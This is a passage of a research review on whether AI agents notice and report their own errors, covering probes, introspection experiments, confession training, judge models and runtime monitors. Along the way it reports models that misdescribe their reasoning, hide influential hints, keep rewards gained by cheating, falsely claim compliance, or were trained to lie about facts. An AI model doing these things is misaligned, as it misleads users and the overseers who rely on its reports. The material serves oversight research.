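A useful report would identify where the work went wrong, but probes have done worst at locating errors. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion parameters, in reasoning mode, on hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. Some problems were beyond the model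 from the start, and some attempts could still have succeeded at every point tested. In the rest, one step made a recoverable attempt unrecoverable, and the probes had to find that step.

For comparison, the researchers used a rule based only on the attempt's length, which always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. Failing steps tend to come late, about 70% of the way through at 4B and 75% at 8B. At 4B, the rule came within two steps of the failing step in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained to find that step did so in 46.3% of cases, and it didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. At 8B, the researchers tried only a different kind of probe, which scored 43% at best, compared with 50% for the rule.

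The probes were only slightly better at the easier task of telling right answers from wrong ones than a classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often it verifies or backtracks. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81, and the classifier reached 0.77 to 0.78. The gap was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had required in advance to count a probe as using information in the activations. With a 50% cutoff, the 8B probe also rated 81% of the attempts lost at a single step as probably correct.

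A probe's results also depend on how researchers train it. A second probe that used the same activations but different training labels and settings gave the opposite result on whether attempts lost at one step looked worse than those that could still have succeeded.

The results from Subhnil and colleagues rule out a strong, easily read signal of which step failed in these two models, but a faint one may still exist, and they don't conclude that the activations lack this information. Their labels came from few restarts and may be too noisy to show a small advantage. Averaging five probes did beat the length rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings. For about half of the attempts, they also read the final step's activations at the wrong position.

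### What the signal could add to a report

If the activations contain a sign of a specific error that the text omits, self-reports could cover more errors than they do now. Developers could train the model to report the sign, or have the harness run a probe and attach its warning to the report. Either way, the user could learn of errors that never appeared in the agent's reasoning. The retry experiment suggests that the signal would be more useful for warning users than for making repairs, since knowing exactly which answers were wrong improved accuracy by only one point but would have made an excellent warning.

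If the probe detects difficulty instead of error, the most the agent could add to its report is something like "I often get problems like this wrong". That doesn't identify an error, and the agent would say the same about a successful attempt. A program that looked only at the task could provide much of the same information.

So far, the signals inside the model seem to reflect both difficulty and errors, but difficulty more. Comparisons within a single problem find a modest signal in some models and none in others, and probes trained to find the failing step add almost nothing to a guess based on length. The evidence that a model detects an error without reporting it is strongest for errors planted in the context, because difficulty can't explain those results. A second reader could also find these planted errors in the transcript, without access to the activations.

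### From small open models to frontier agents

These studies used open models because outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, most of them under 15 billion, and nearly all are far weaker than the models behind current agents. They answered self-contained mathematics questions.

It is unclear whether the signal would be stronger or weaker in frontier models. The largest model has the highest score in Yuan and colleagues' table, though that score is based on 100 problems, of which the model solved a third. But longer reasoning may make the signal harder to read. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a linear probe on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort scored only 0.64 on one measure of success, and a more flexible classifier recovered some of the loss, scoring 0.76. When an agent reasons at length and uses tools, its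 outcome also depends more on what happens after it starts, which activations recorded beforehand can't contain.

Tests of probes on agents need controls for task difficulty and run length, just as tests of stated confidence do. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) sets out a suitable design. It probes a model's activations after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns, compares successful and failed runs of the same task, and tests the probe against a baseline that uses only the length of the run. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) addresses whether a probe trained on ordinary tool calls still works when someone has tampered with the tools' outputs.

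Some limits apply however capable the model is. After the failed `cd` in the website run, the activations could at most have reflected a general doubt about blank screens. Activations also depend on the text the model can still read, so once a summary has replaced an early step, a probe applied at the final message can't recover what the activations reflected during that step. A harness that relied on probes would have to run them throughout the task and store the scores outside the model's context.

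## Tests of whether models can introspect

A probe reads a model's activations from outside, but an agent's report can contain only what the model puts into words. If a model could examine its own activations, which researchers call introspection, an agent might report a doubt that left no trace in its transcript. Since 2025, researchers have tested for this ability mainly by altering a model's activations and checking whether the model notices.

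Human introspection is not a very high standard for models to meet. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

### Four criteria

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can produce similar descriptions that don't match anything the model did. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives an example in which Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps. In the last step, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. An agent's statement that it "carefully reviewed every file" could likewise reflect how people describe their work rather than what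 the agent did.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state, including accuracy, grounding and internality. A description is grounded if a different state would have produced a different description. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer may only be repeating what it learned in training. Internality requires the state to influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written.

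The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register a fact about its state before putting it into words. Suppose a researcher stimulates the neurons that make a model say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because the stimulation has made it the most likely next word. It has named its state correctly without recognising it. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence that models meet this criterion.

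Internality is the most contested of the four. Comșa and Shanahan asked a Gemini model about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words and that it cannot see. At a low setting, Gemini judged the temperature to be low because its recent responses had been consistent. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting affected the text, which in turn affected the answer. Critics cited in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) say introspection requires privileged access, meaning the model has information about itself that an outside reader lacks.

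The stricter definition of introspection, which requires privileged access, is the relevant one here. An agent can usefully find its error by re-reading its transcript, but a second model could do the same, as FaithDetector did with false claims in work reports. Only privileged access could reveal errors that no reader of the transcript would find.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey worked with Anthropic's Claude models, whose activations he could read and change. To find the activation pattern for a concept such as "dust", he prompted the model with "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The resulting vector represents the concept.

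The model then read an explanation that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, followed by a question asking whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activations h at one layer of the network, starting just before the question:

h′ = h + αv

α is the strength of the injection. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the model could not detect the injection by reading the prompt.

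A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. At the best injection strength and layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network), Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The released Claude models claimed no false detections in 100 control trials, although their true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often, so the vectors were not simply pushing it towards agreement.

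In one failed trial, where the injected concept was the ocean, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of denying an injection, noticed that the word was odd, and changed its answer. The new answer was right, but it does not meet the internality criterion because the model had read its own output.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models Lindsey tested, but among the others, performance was not closely related to general ability. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests made many false claims. For base models, which have not been trained as assistants, the rate of correct detections was no higher than the rate of false alarms.

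The explanation in the prompt, which agents don't get in ordinary use, also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept.

### Did you mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to error detection. He put a random word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. But when he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own and to invent a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply had no such effect. The model therefore seems to compare what it said with an internal record of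 what it had been about to say.

An agent that can compare its actions with its intentions could catch some slips but not mistakes, because a mistaken action matches the agent's intention. The website agent meant to run its `cd` command and did run it, so this comparison would not have revealed an error.

### Sensing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed an injected concept and named it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts and measured noticing and naming separately. Both models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. Of the 4,733 wrong names that Qwen3-235B gave, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected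 concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, but the guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

In a further experiment, the model's own earlier turn contained the concept word in place of its usual "Ok". This clue helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. For Qwen, the largest gain at any layer was 17.7 percentage points in naming and 11.4 in noticing. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models sense that something has changed and work out what it was by other means. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people genuinely sense that something is off and then make up an explanation.

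Even tests of whether a model notices an injection need careful controls, because the injection may make it more likely to say yes to any question. At one layer and strength, the injected Qwen model agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where it said yes clearly more often to the question about its own injection than to the control questions. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) also lists a general shift towards yes as a weakness of such tests.

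### Introspection or a sense of oddity

Singh and colleagues argue that even a clean result would not establish introspection in the strong sense. If a test has only normal and injected trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a correct answer cannot show which one the model detected.

In a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it, but the model's activations are not changed. When the models could report only an injected thought or no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original trials but also reported injected thoughts on many gaslight trials. When they could also report manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while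 Qwen tended to report no intervention. Gemma 3 27B passed the two-way test and failed the three-way one.

Another objection is that accuracy alone cannot show how a model arrives at an answer. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, but nobody would say the program monitors itself. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's states as states, though they don't claim that models lack one.

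Other tests fail at an earlier stage. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues showed that the labels could be predicted from the input alone. They trained simple classifiers on the words' initial representations, before the network had processed them, and the classifiers did as well as the models or better.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that detecting an internal anomaly can be a form of introspection. On their reading of Lindsey's criteria, it qualifies if the report is grounded and internal and does more than translate the state into words. They asked models which of ten words in a prompt had received an injection, with "none" as a possible answer. The text never changed, and they scored only the first token of the answer, so a model could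 not improve its score by reading its own reply.

| Model | Named the right position | Wrongly named a position when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

A random choice among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The scores are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and results varied widely among them. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama named a position in 87% of the trials that had no injection. Zou and colleagues tested only the concepts that the models had located best in a preliminary round, so the scores are better than they would be for concepts in general.

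For error reporting, whether this ability is called introspection matters less than its false alarms. A vague sense that something is odd would help a user, whatever its mechanism, if it occurred more often at wrong steps than at right ones. But if an odd prompt can trigger it as easily as an internal disturbance can, it will also occur when the agent has handled unfamiliar material correctly.

### Why the answer is usually no

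In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how open models detect injected concepts. They found features (patterns of activity in the network), which they call gates, that make the model answer no by default. The model reports a detection only when other features in earlier layers respond to an injection and switch the gates off. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

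Base models lacked this circuit. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. OLMo, whose developers publish every stage of its training, gained the ability to detect injections with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Training on good examples alone did not produce it.

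Macar and colleagues suspected that training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals. The table shows the result alongside the earlier ones.

| Model | Noticed the injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | – | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, by layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–54% | 1–14% | 0 in 30 |
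| Llama 3.1 405B, by layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–32% | 1–13% | 0 in 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Macar and colleagues take the last row to mean that models have more introspective ability than they normally show. In signal detection terms, the result may largely reflect a lower threshold for reporting. Under the bell-curve model, the altered Gemma has a d′ of about 1.8. The original would have the same d′ if its true false-alarm rate were about 0.1%, which is so low that a test would usually find no false alarms. That is still encouraging for self-reporting, because it means the original model had information that its default answer did not reveal.

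When Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as in control trials, but the last layers suppressed the difference. Zou and colleagues found a small group of components that affects whether the model reports a position and another that selects which position. When they restored the first group to its undisturbed values, this suppressed reports even though the second group still carried the position.

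Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tracked the gap between the information inside OLMo 3 32B and the model's answers during training. The model was given nine numbered sentences, one of which had received an injection, and had to identify that sentence. After 8.4 billion tokens of training text, a probe identified it in 98.3% of trials, while the model's answers were right in 11.1%, the rate expected by chance. By the end of base training, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%. The model's accuracy depended heavily on the set-up, falling to 37.7% when the injection was made six layers later.

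Even in a network with random weights, before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The location of an injection is thus easy information to recover, and Rubin and colleagues warn that reporting it need not imply broad access to the rest of the computation. (The base model's success does not contradict Macar and colleagues, who tested a yes-or-no question.)

An internal state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state representing pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. But no method of asking produced more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The same model could learn to name the state without error, so it lacked a link between the state and its reports.

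### Which representations a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a general account of what models can report about their own processing in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found a small set of internal representations that a model can report, call up on request and reason with. It cannot do this with the much larger remainder of its processing. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this to the difference between deliberately planning a shopping trip and adjusting your posture while reading without noticing.

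To find these representations, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the model's chance of producing each token, now or later in the text. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts to separate concepts the model is generally ready to talk about from those that happen to affect the next word in one context. The method, which they call the Jacobian lens, can then be applied to a new activation to get a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say.

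Some of these words never appeared in the output. In one example, the lens showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 registering a bug in code it was reading. When the whole set of representations was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input but had trouble with complex reasoning.

If the account is right, there are two kinds of error signals. The agent could mention a signal that reaches this set, such as the bug in the code, so leaving it out of a report would be a failure to notice it in words or to disclose it. A trained probe might read a signal outside the set that the model has no means of expressing. The lens can't settle every case, because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its developers consider it approximate and incomplete.

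### Invented accounts of reasoning

Outside these laboratory set-ups, models often misdescribe their own processing. Lindsey notes that they can fail to accurately describe the internal mechanisms they use for calculations. A model that explains a sum as adding the units and carrying the one may be reciting the textbook method. Its explanation can be false even when the answer is right, and the user cannot tell from the text.

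Reasoning models also leave out influences on their answers. In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in questions and checked whether models mentioned a hint in their written reasoning when it had changed their answer. The models mentioned it in only a minority of those cases.

When a model's explanation omits a hint that changed its answer, the model may be unaware of the hint's influence or may be failing to report it. The model can see the hint in its prompt, but researchers know that the hint changed the answer because they also ran the question without it. The model has only one run, so it would need some access to how it reached the answer to know that it would otherwise have answered differently. Similarly, an agent whose choice of method depended on a stray comment in a file can honestly list the files it read but may be unable to say which of them influenced its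 choice.

Tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour have given mixed results. Binder, Chua and colleagues found in *Looking Inward* (2024) that a model predicted its own responses better than a different model trained on the same responses. The models struggled when the behaviour involved a long output, such as a story. Lindsey reports the objection that a model could have this advantage without introspection, because it resembles itself more closely than any other model does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared the grammatical judgements of 21 open models with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences, and found no sign of privileged access. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports, using a newer benchmark, that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, though the ability did not carry over readily from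 one task to another.

### From injected concepts to real errors

Injected concepts are out of place in the conversation by design, and in Rubin and colleagues' main experiment the injection was four times as large as a typical activation. Errors don't always stand out this way. In the website run, for example, the failed `cd` looked just like a successful one.

Errors are most likely to leave an internal trace when the model had something to weigh, such as a guess between two file formats or a bug it half noticed while reading. An introspective agent could report more about these errors than its transcript shows. However, it would have to do so unprompted, and both Lindsey and Macar et al. found that detection got worse when the model wasn't told what to look for.

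The "apple" guesses suggest that asking a model for details can produce wrong ones. At its best layer, Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7% of injections and named 12.9%, so it identified the content in roughly four out of ten detections. An agent might have a similarly vague sense that a step had gone wrong. If a user pressed it to explain, it might well name a common fault that it did not commit. Its warning would be more useful and more honest if it said only that something about the step seemed off. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that a model often has no more than this vague sense.

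Geiping points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) that introspective reports are hard to check against anything outside the model. Reports about errors are easier to check, because tests can establish whether a step was wrong. Researchers could collect steps that an agent got right and wrong without interference, ask the agent which ones it doubts, and ask a second model the same question about the same transcript. If the agent picked out the wrong steps more accurately, it would have information that the transcript does not contain. None of the injection experiments makes this comparison, because they test disturbances that researchers introduce rather than the agent's own errors. Models also judge their own patches more leniently than other people's, so an agent could have privileged access to its doubts and still do worse than a stricter second model.

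## Attempts to make agents notice and report more

The share of its shortfalls that an agent reports equals the share it notices times the share of those it discloses, so attempts to improve reporting can target either step. Prompts have had mixed results. Adding "Wait" after a planted error helped, but Kraishan's instruction to check every tool result had no measurable effect, and asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs made it doubt working patches about as much as failing ones. Researchers have also trained models to report on themselves, trained a second model to check the first, and added ordinary software to monitor the run.

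### Training models to report their failures

If one reward covers both the work and the message about it, a model that admits a fault risks a lower score. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a training method called confessions, which rewards the two separately. After finishing a task, the model is asked for a full account of how well it followed its instructions. A grader scores this account only for accuracy, and the score does not affect the reward for the task. A model that cheated can keep any reward it gained by cheating and receive more for admitting it.

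This removes a reason to conceal, so it should raise disclosure, but it gives the model no information about what went wrong. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already produces some of the time, and a model will hardly ever describe a specific error it has no sign of. If the website agent had written a hundred accounts of its work at step 22, probably none would have mentioned the wrong folder, and training would have had nothing to strengthen. A language model that grades the agent's transcript without an answer key may well miss the error too, and reward the claim that the site is in the repository.

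Training could still help a model detect more of its errors if it learned to check its work before writing its report. But the model could instead learn to list more possible errors, which would add false alarms along with true reports.

OpenAI's results suggest that withholding known failures was not the main problem in its tests. GPT-5 confessed fairly well when asked, even without the training, and the training improved its confessions slightly. Among the confessions that missed a failure, the researchers found none, before or after training, in which the model seemed to leave out something it knew. The misses came from confusion or ambiguity, so the improvement probably came from more thorough accounts. On some tests, the trained model also confessed slightly more often to things it had not done, which fits a lower threshold for reporting.

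In other settings, models do conceal information, and training can reduce this. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to report honestly in situations where they would otherwise have lied, and average honesty rose from 27% to 52% across five tests that differed from the training. Three of the tests used models that the researchers had deliberately trained to lie about particular facts. These models already had the information, so the training improved only their disclosure. The training also needs some dishonesty to correct. In another group's experiment, teaching a model to give honest self-reports had almost no wider effect when the model was already giving them.

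A small independent replication of the confessions method shows how a failure to check can look like dishonesty. Qwen3-8B had to write five sentences of 12 or 18 words each and give each one's word count in brackets. It nearly always gave the number the task had asked for, whatever the real length. A smaller model graded the text, and a program that counted the words graded the confession. The confessions became more accurate over 100 training steps. They stayed accurate when extra instructions pressed the model to look successful, but became much less accurate when the instructions ordered it to claim full compliance.

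The replication also tested several models without confession training. Most of their false confessions disappeared when the request made them number every word in their reasoning before confessing. Larger models more often counted without being told to. Most of the false confessions therefore seem to have come from not counting rather than from hiding a miscount. A model might also take the demand to count as a sign that someone will check, but that seems less likely at this size. Word counts are an easy case for this remedy because the text contains everything the model needs. The website agent, by contrast, could not have learned where its pages were by rereading.

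### Training models to introspect

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tried to train a model to notice disturbances in its own activations. They showed the model ten numbered sentences, added a concept vector to the activations for one of them, and trained the model to give that sentence's number. They avoided yes-or-no questions because adding a vector made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater.

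| Model | Right sentence before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Random guessing would give 10%. The figures are averages over many layers and injection strengths, which makes the larger models look worse than they are. Both the 3B and the 8B model already reached 100% at their best setting before training, so training mainly extended the range of settings where they succeeded.

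Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to a task the model had not been trained on, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The 1B model's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so on average the trained model did little better than chance, and it is unclear why the untrained one did so much worse. Accuracy did reach 100% in the best settings.

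The model learns to locate a vector that a researcher has added, not its own errors, and Hahami and colleagues leave open whether the skill would extend to natural cases such as faulty reasoning. If it did, it could help an agent detect more of the errors that leave an internal trace. A prompt can also bring out signals that a model already has. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9% by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

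### Asking other models to find the first mistake

A second model can look for errors without the agent's cooperation. Rahman and colleagues tested this with TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Each judge model read the task and the whole run, then returned the number of the step where it thought the run first went wrong, or −1 if it found no error.

| Judge | Exact step, software | Within three steps, software | Exact step, computer use |
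|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% |

An exact match is a strict standard, since the two human annotators did not always choose the same step either. A judge that is off by two steps would still save a user a lot of reading. But even the best judge was off by more than three steps, or found no error, in about half of the failed software runs.

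Rahman and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a run went wrong is much easier than finding where. The best F1 scores for spotting failed runs were 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use. However, 306 of the 600 software runs and 541 of the 721 computer-use runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 67.5% and 85.7%. These scores are therefore very weak evidence that the judges could tell failed runs from successful ones.

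The judges also differed in how readily they flagged a run. Based on the published rates for software, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs and about 55% of the sound ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% and about 17%. Their sensitivities (d′) are both low, at about 0.8 and 0.5, and much of the difference in the failures they caught comes from GPT-5.5's lower threshold for flagging. The judges did better on the short biology analyses, where the best one found the exact step in 63.2% of the failed analyses and had an F1 of 80.0%, compared with 54% for flagging everything.

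### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues then built their own checker, Scout, from an open model with 4 billion parameters. They started with 2,416 runs in which every step was labeled correct or incorrect. Because the labels came without explanations, they gave each run and its labels to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote a step-by-step analysis. They kept an analysis only if its verdicts matched the labels exactly. They trained Scout to imitate these analyses on 1,904 of the runs.

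In a further stage of reinforcement learning, Scout wrote four analyses of its own for each run and received a reward for each:

reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 if the verdict on the whole run is right

For a failed run, the step score is the share of correct steps that Scout marked correct, multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it marked wrong. For a run without mistakes, the score is 1 if Scout marked every step correct and 0 otherwise.

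In a failed run of 30 steps, 5 of them wrong, Scout earns a reward of 0 if it marks everything correct, because it catches none of the wrong steps and gets the verdict wrong. If it marks everything wrong, the step score is still 0 and it gets only the 0.3 for the verdict. If it catches 3 of the 5 wrong steps and wrongly flags 1 of the 25 correct ones, the step score is 0.6 × 0.96, or about 0.58, and the reward is about 0.70. Averaging the two shares instead of multiplying them would have given a step score of 0.5 for marking everything correct, and a model could easily have settled on that answer because most steps are correct. The 0.3 for the verdict gives Scout a signal to learn from before it has caught its first wrong step.

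The same formula would also work for scoring self-reports. A blanket caveat is like marking every step wrong, and a report that everything went well is like marking every step correct. Neither would score well on a failed run.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger judges, including on biology runs, which they excluded from its training. They also used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task, keeping the one it rated most likely to be correct.

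| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| One attempt, best of three agents | 81.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

On the biology tasks, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. The gain on Terminal-Bench is large, but it amounts to seven or eight of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout beat Gemini 3.0 Flash by about 3 tasks in 500. Choosing among attempts at the same task requires more than recognising hard tasks. Scout did this with at least modest success, while Yuan and colleagues' probe did little better than a random pick. But a good ranking doesn't require finding the faulty step, and the table shows how much better the chosen work was, not how many errors a user would have heard about.

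### Whether an agent could learn this for its own work

Scout is much smaller than the models whose runs it reads. If it can find mistakes that larger judges miss, those judges probably lacked practice at this task, not the knowledge or capacity for it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that an agent could eventually use this skill to find its own mistakes. They have not tested this, and there are reasons to expect a smaller gain when agents check themselves.

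An agent reviews its own run with the same beliefs that produced it, and Khullar and colleagues found that agents tend to judge their own work leniently. Training might remove this leniency, particularly if the reward penalized it, but Scout's results can't show that because Scout only judged other agents.

The labels also limit what any model could learn from them. Annotators judged each step on the evidence the agent had, so they might not have marked the failed `cd` in the website run as a mistake. A model trained on such labels would be unlikely to learn to doubt a blank screen.

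An agent that learns to recognise a certain kind of error will presumably also repair it. A user would then get better work, but the agent might not report a larger share of the errors that remain.

Confession training and Scout's training could be combined by grading the agent's account of its own run against human labels for each step. The labels would supply information that a grader reading the transcript may lack. However, people would have to label thousands of runs step by step, and repeat the work as agents begin to make different mistakes.

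### Checks that run alongside the agent

Ordinary software can check some things during a run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared two approaches, mostly on small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One is a statistical monitor that learns from successful runs what a normal step looks like, including its wording, timing and choice of tool, and raises an alarm when the steps drift too far from that. The other is a set of fixed checks that use the tool results the agent received to recompute any total it states, and confirm that it made every call the task required.

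On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of successful runs. The check on totals caught 60% of failures, and adding the check on required calls raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 successful runs. Dubey had written the two checks after looking at failures in this set, so he tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. They caught 93% of the failures, again with no false alarms.

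Such checks work because someone knows which calls the task requires and that the answer is a total. They also can't detect a plausible but wrong value from a tool, which Dubey concludes would take an outside reference. The monitor needs no such description of the task, but it does not transfer well between models. When Dubey set it up on one model's runs and applied it to another's, it could not tell failures from successes (AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.89 after he refitted it to the new model).

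When a check failed, Dubey returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. He tried this with several kinds of message on 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer.

| What the agent received | Wrong runs put right |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a fresh attempt from that step | 16% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| A general instruction to re-check | 36% |
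| The finding, with its values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Only the 45% result is reliably better than a fresh attempt after accounting for the number of messages he tested. Across all 120 runs, that method raised success from 52% to 73% without making any correct run fail. Giving the agent the values did not improve success further, although 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. The agents could apparently do the arithmetic but lacked a reason to redo it. Kraishan's instruction to check after every call did not give them one, because it was the same whether the result was right or wrong.

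Dubey measured repairs, not reports, but the checks could raise detection in the same way, by turning a silent failure into an explicit message. Agents in Kraishan's trials rarely overlooked such messages. A harness could also attach a failed check's result to the final message, so the user would learn of the problem even if the agent didn't mention it.

### Whether different models miss the same errors

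A second model adds most when it catches errors that the first one misses. Dubey found a clear case of this with a language model and a statistical monitor, which differ more from each other than two language models do. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, recognised every run in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted tool results. On the same set of runs, the monitor caught every case of corrupted tool results.

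According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models make more of the same errors if they come from one developer or share an architecture, and also if they are individually accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect on judges that had to pick the better of two responses. They express it as the number of fully independent judges that would carry the same amount of information:

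effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The errors of ten small open judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, as the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

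The errors of one frontier judge and one small open judge had a correlation of only 0.07, but a weak judge's errors can be independent simply because it makes so many. When five small judges were added to the six frontier ones, the majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok.

Some of the shared errors may not be errors. These tests count a judge as wrong when it disagrees with the reference label, so if the label is doubtful, several good judges will be marked wrong together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern between language models and a different type of scoring model. Its possible explanations include training the judges share and unstated conventions among the human raters, but the data can't distinguish between them.

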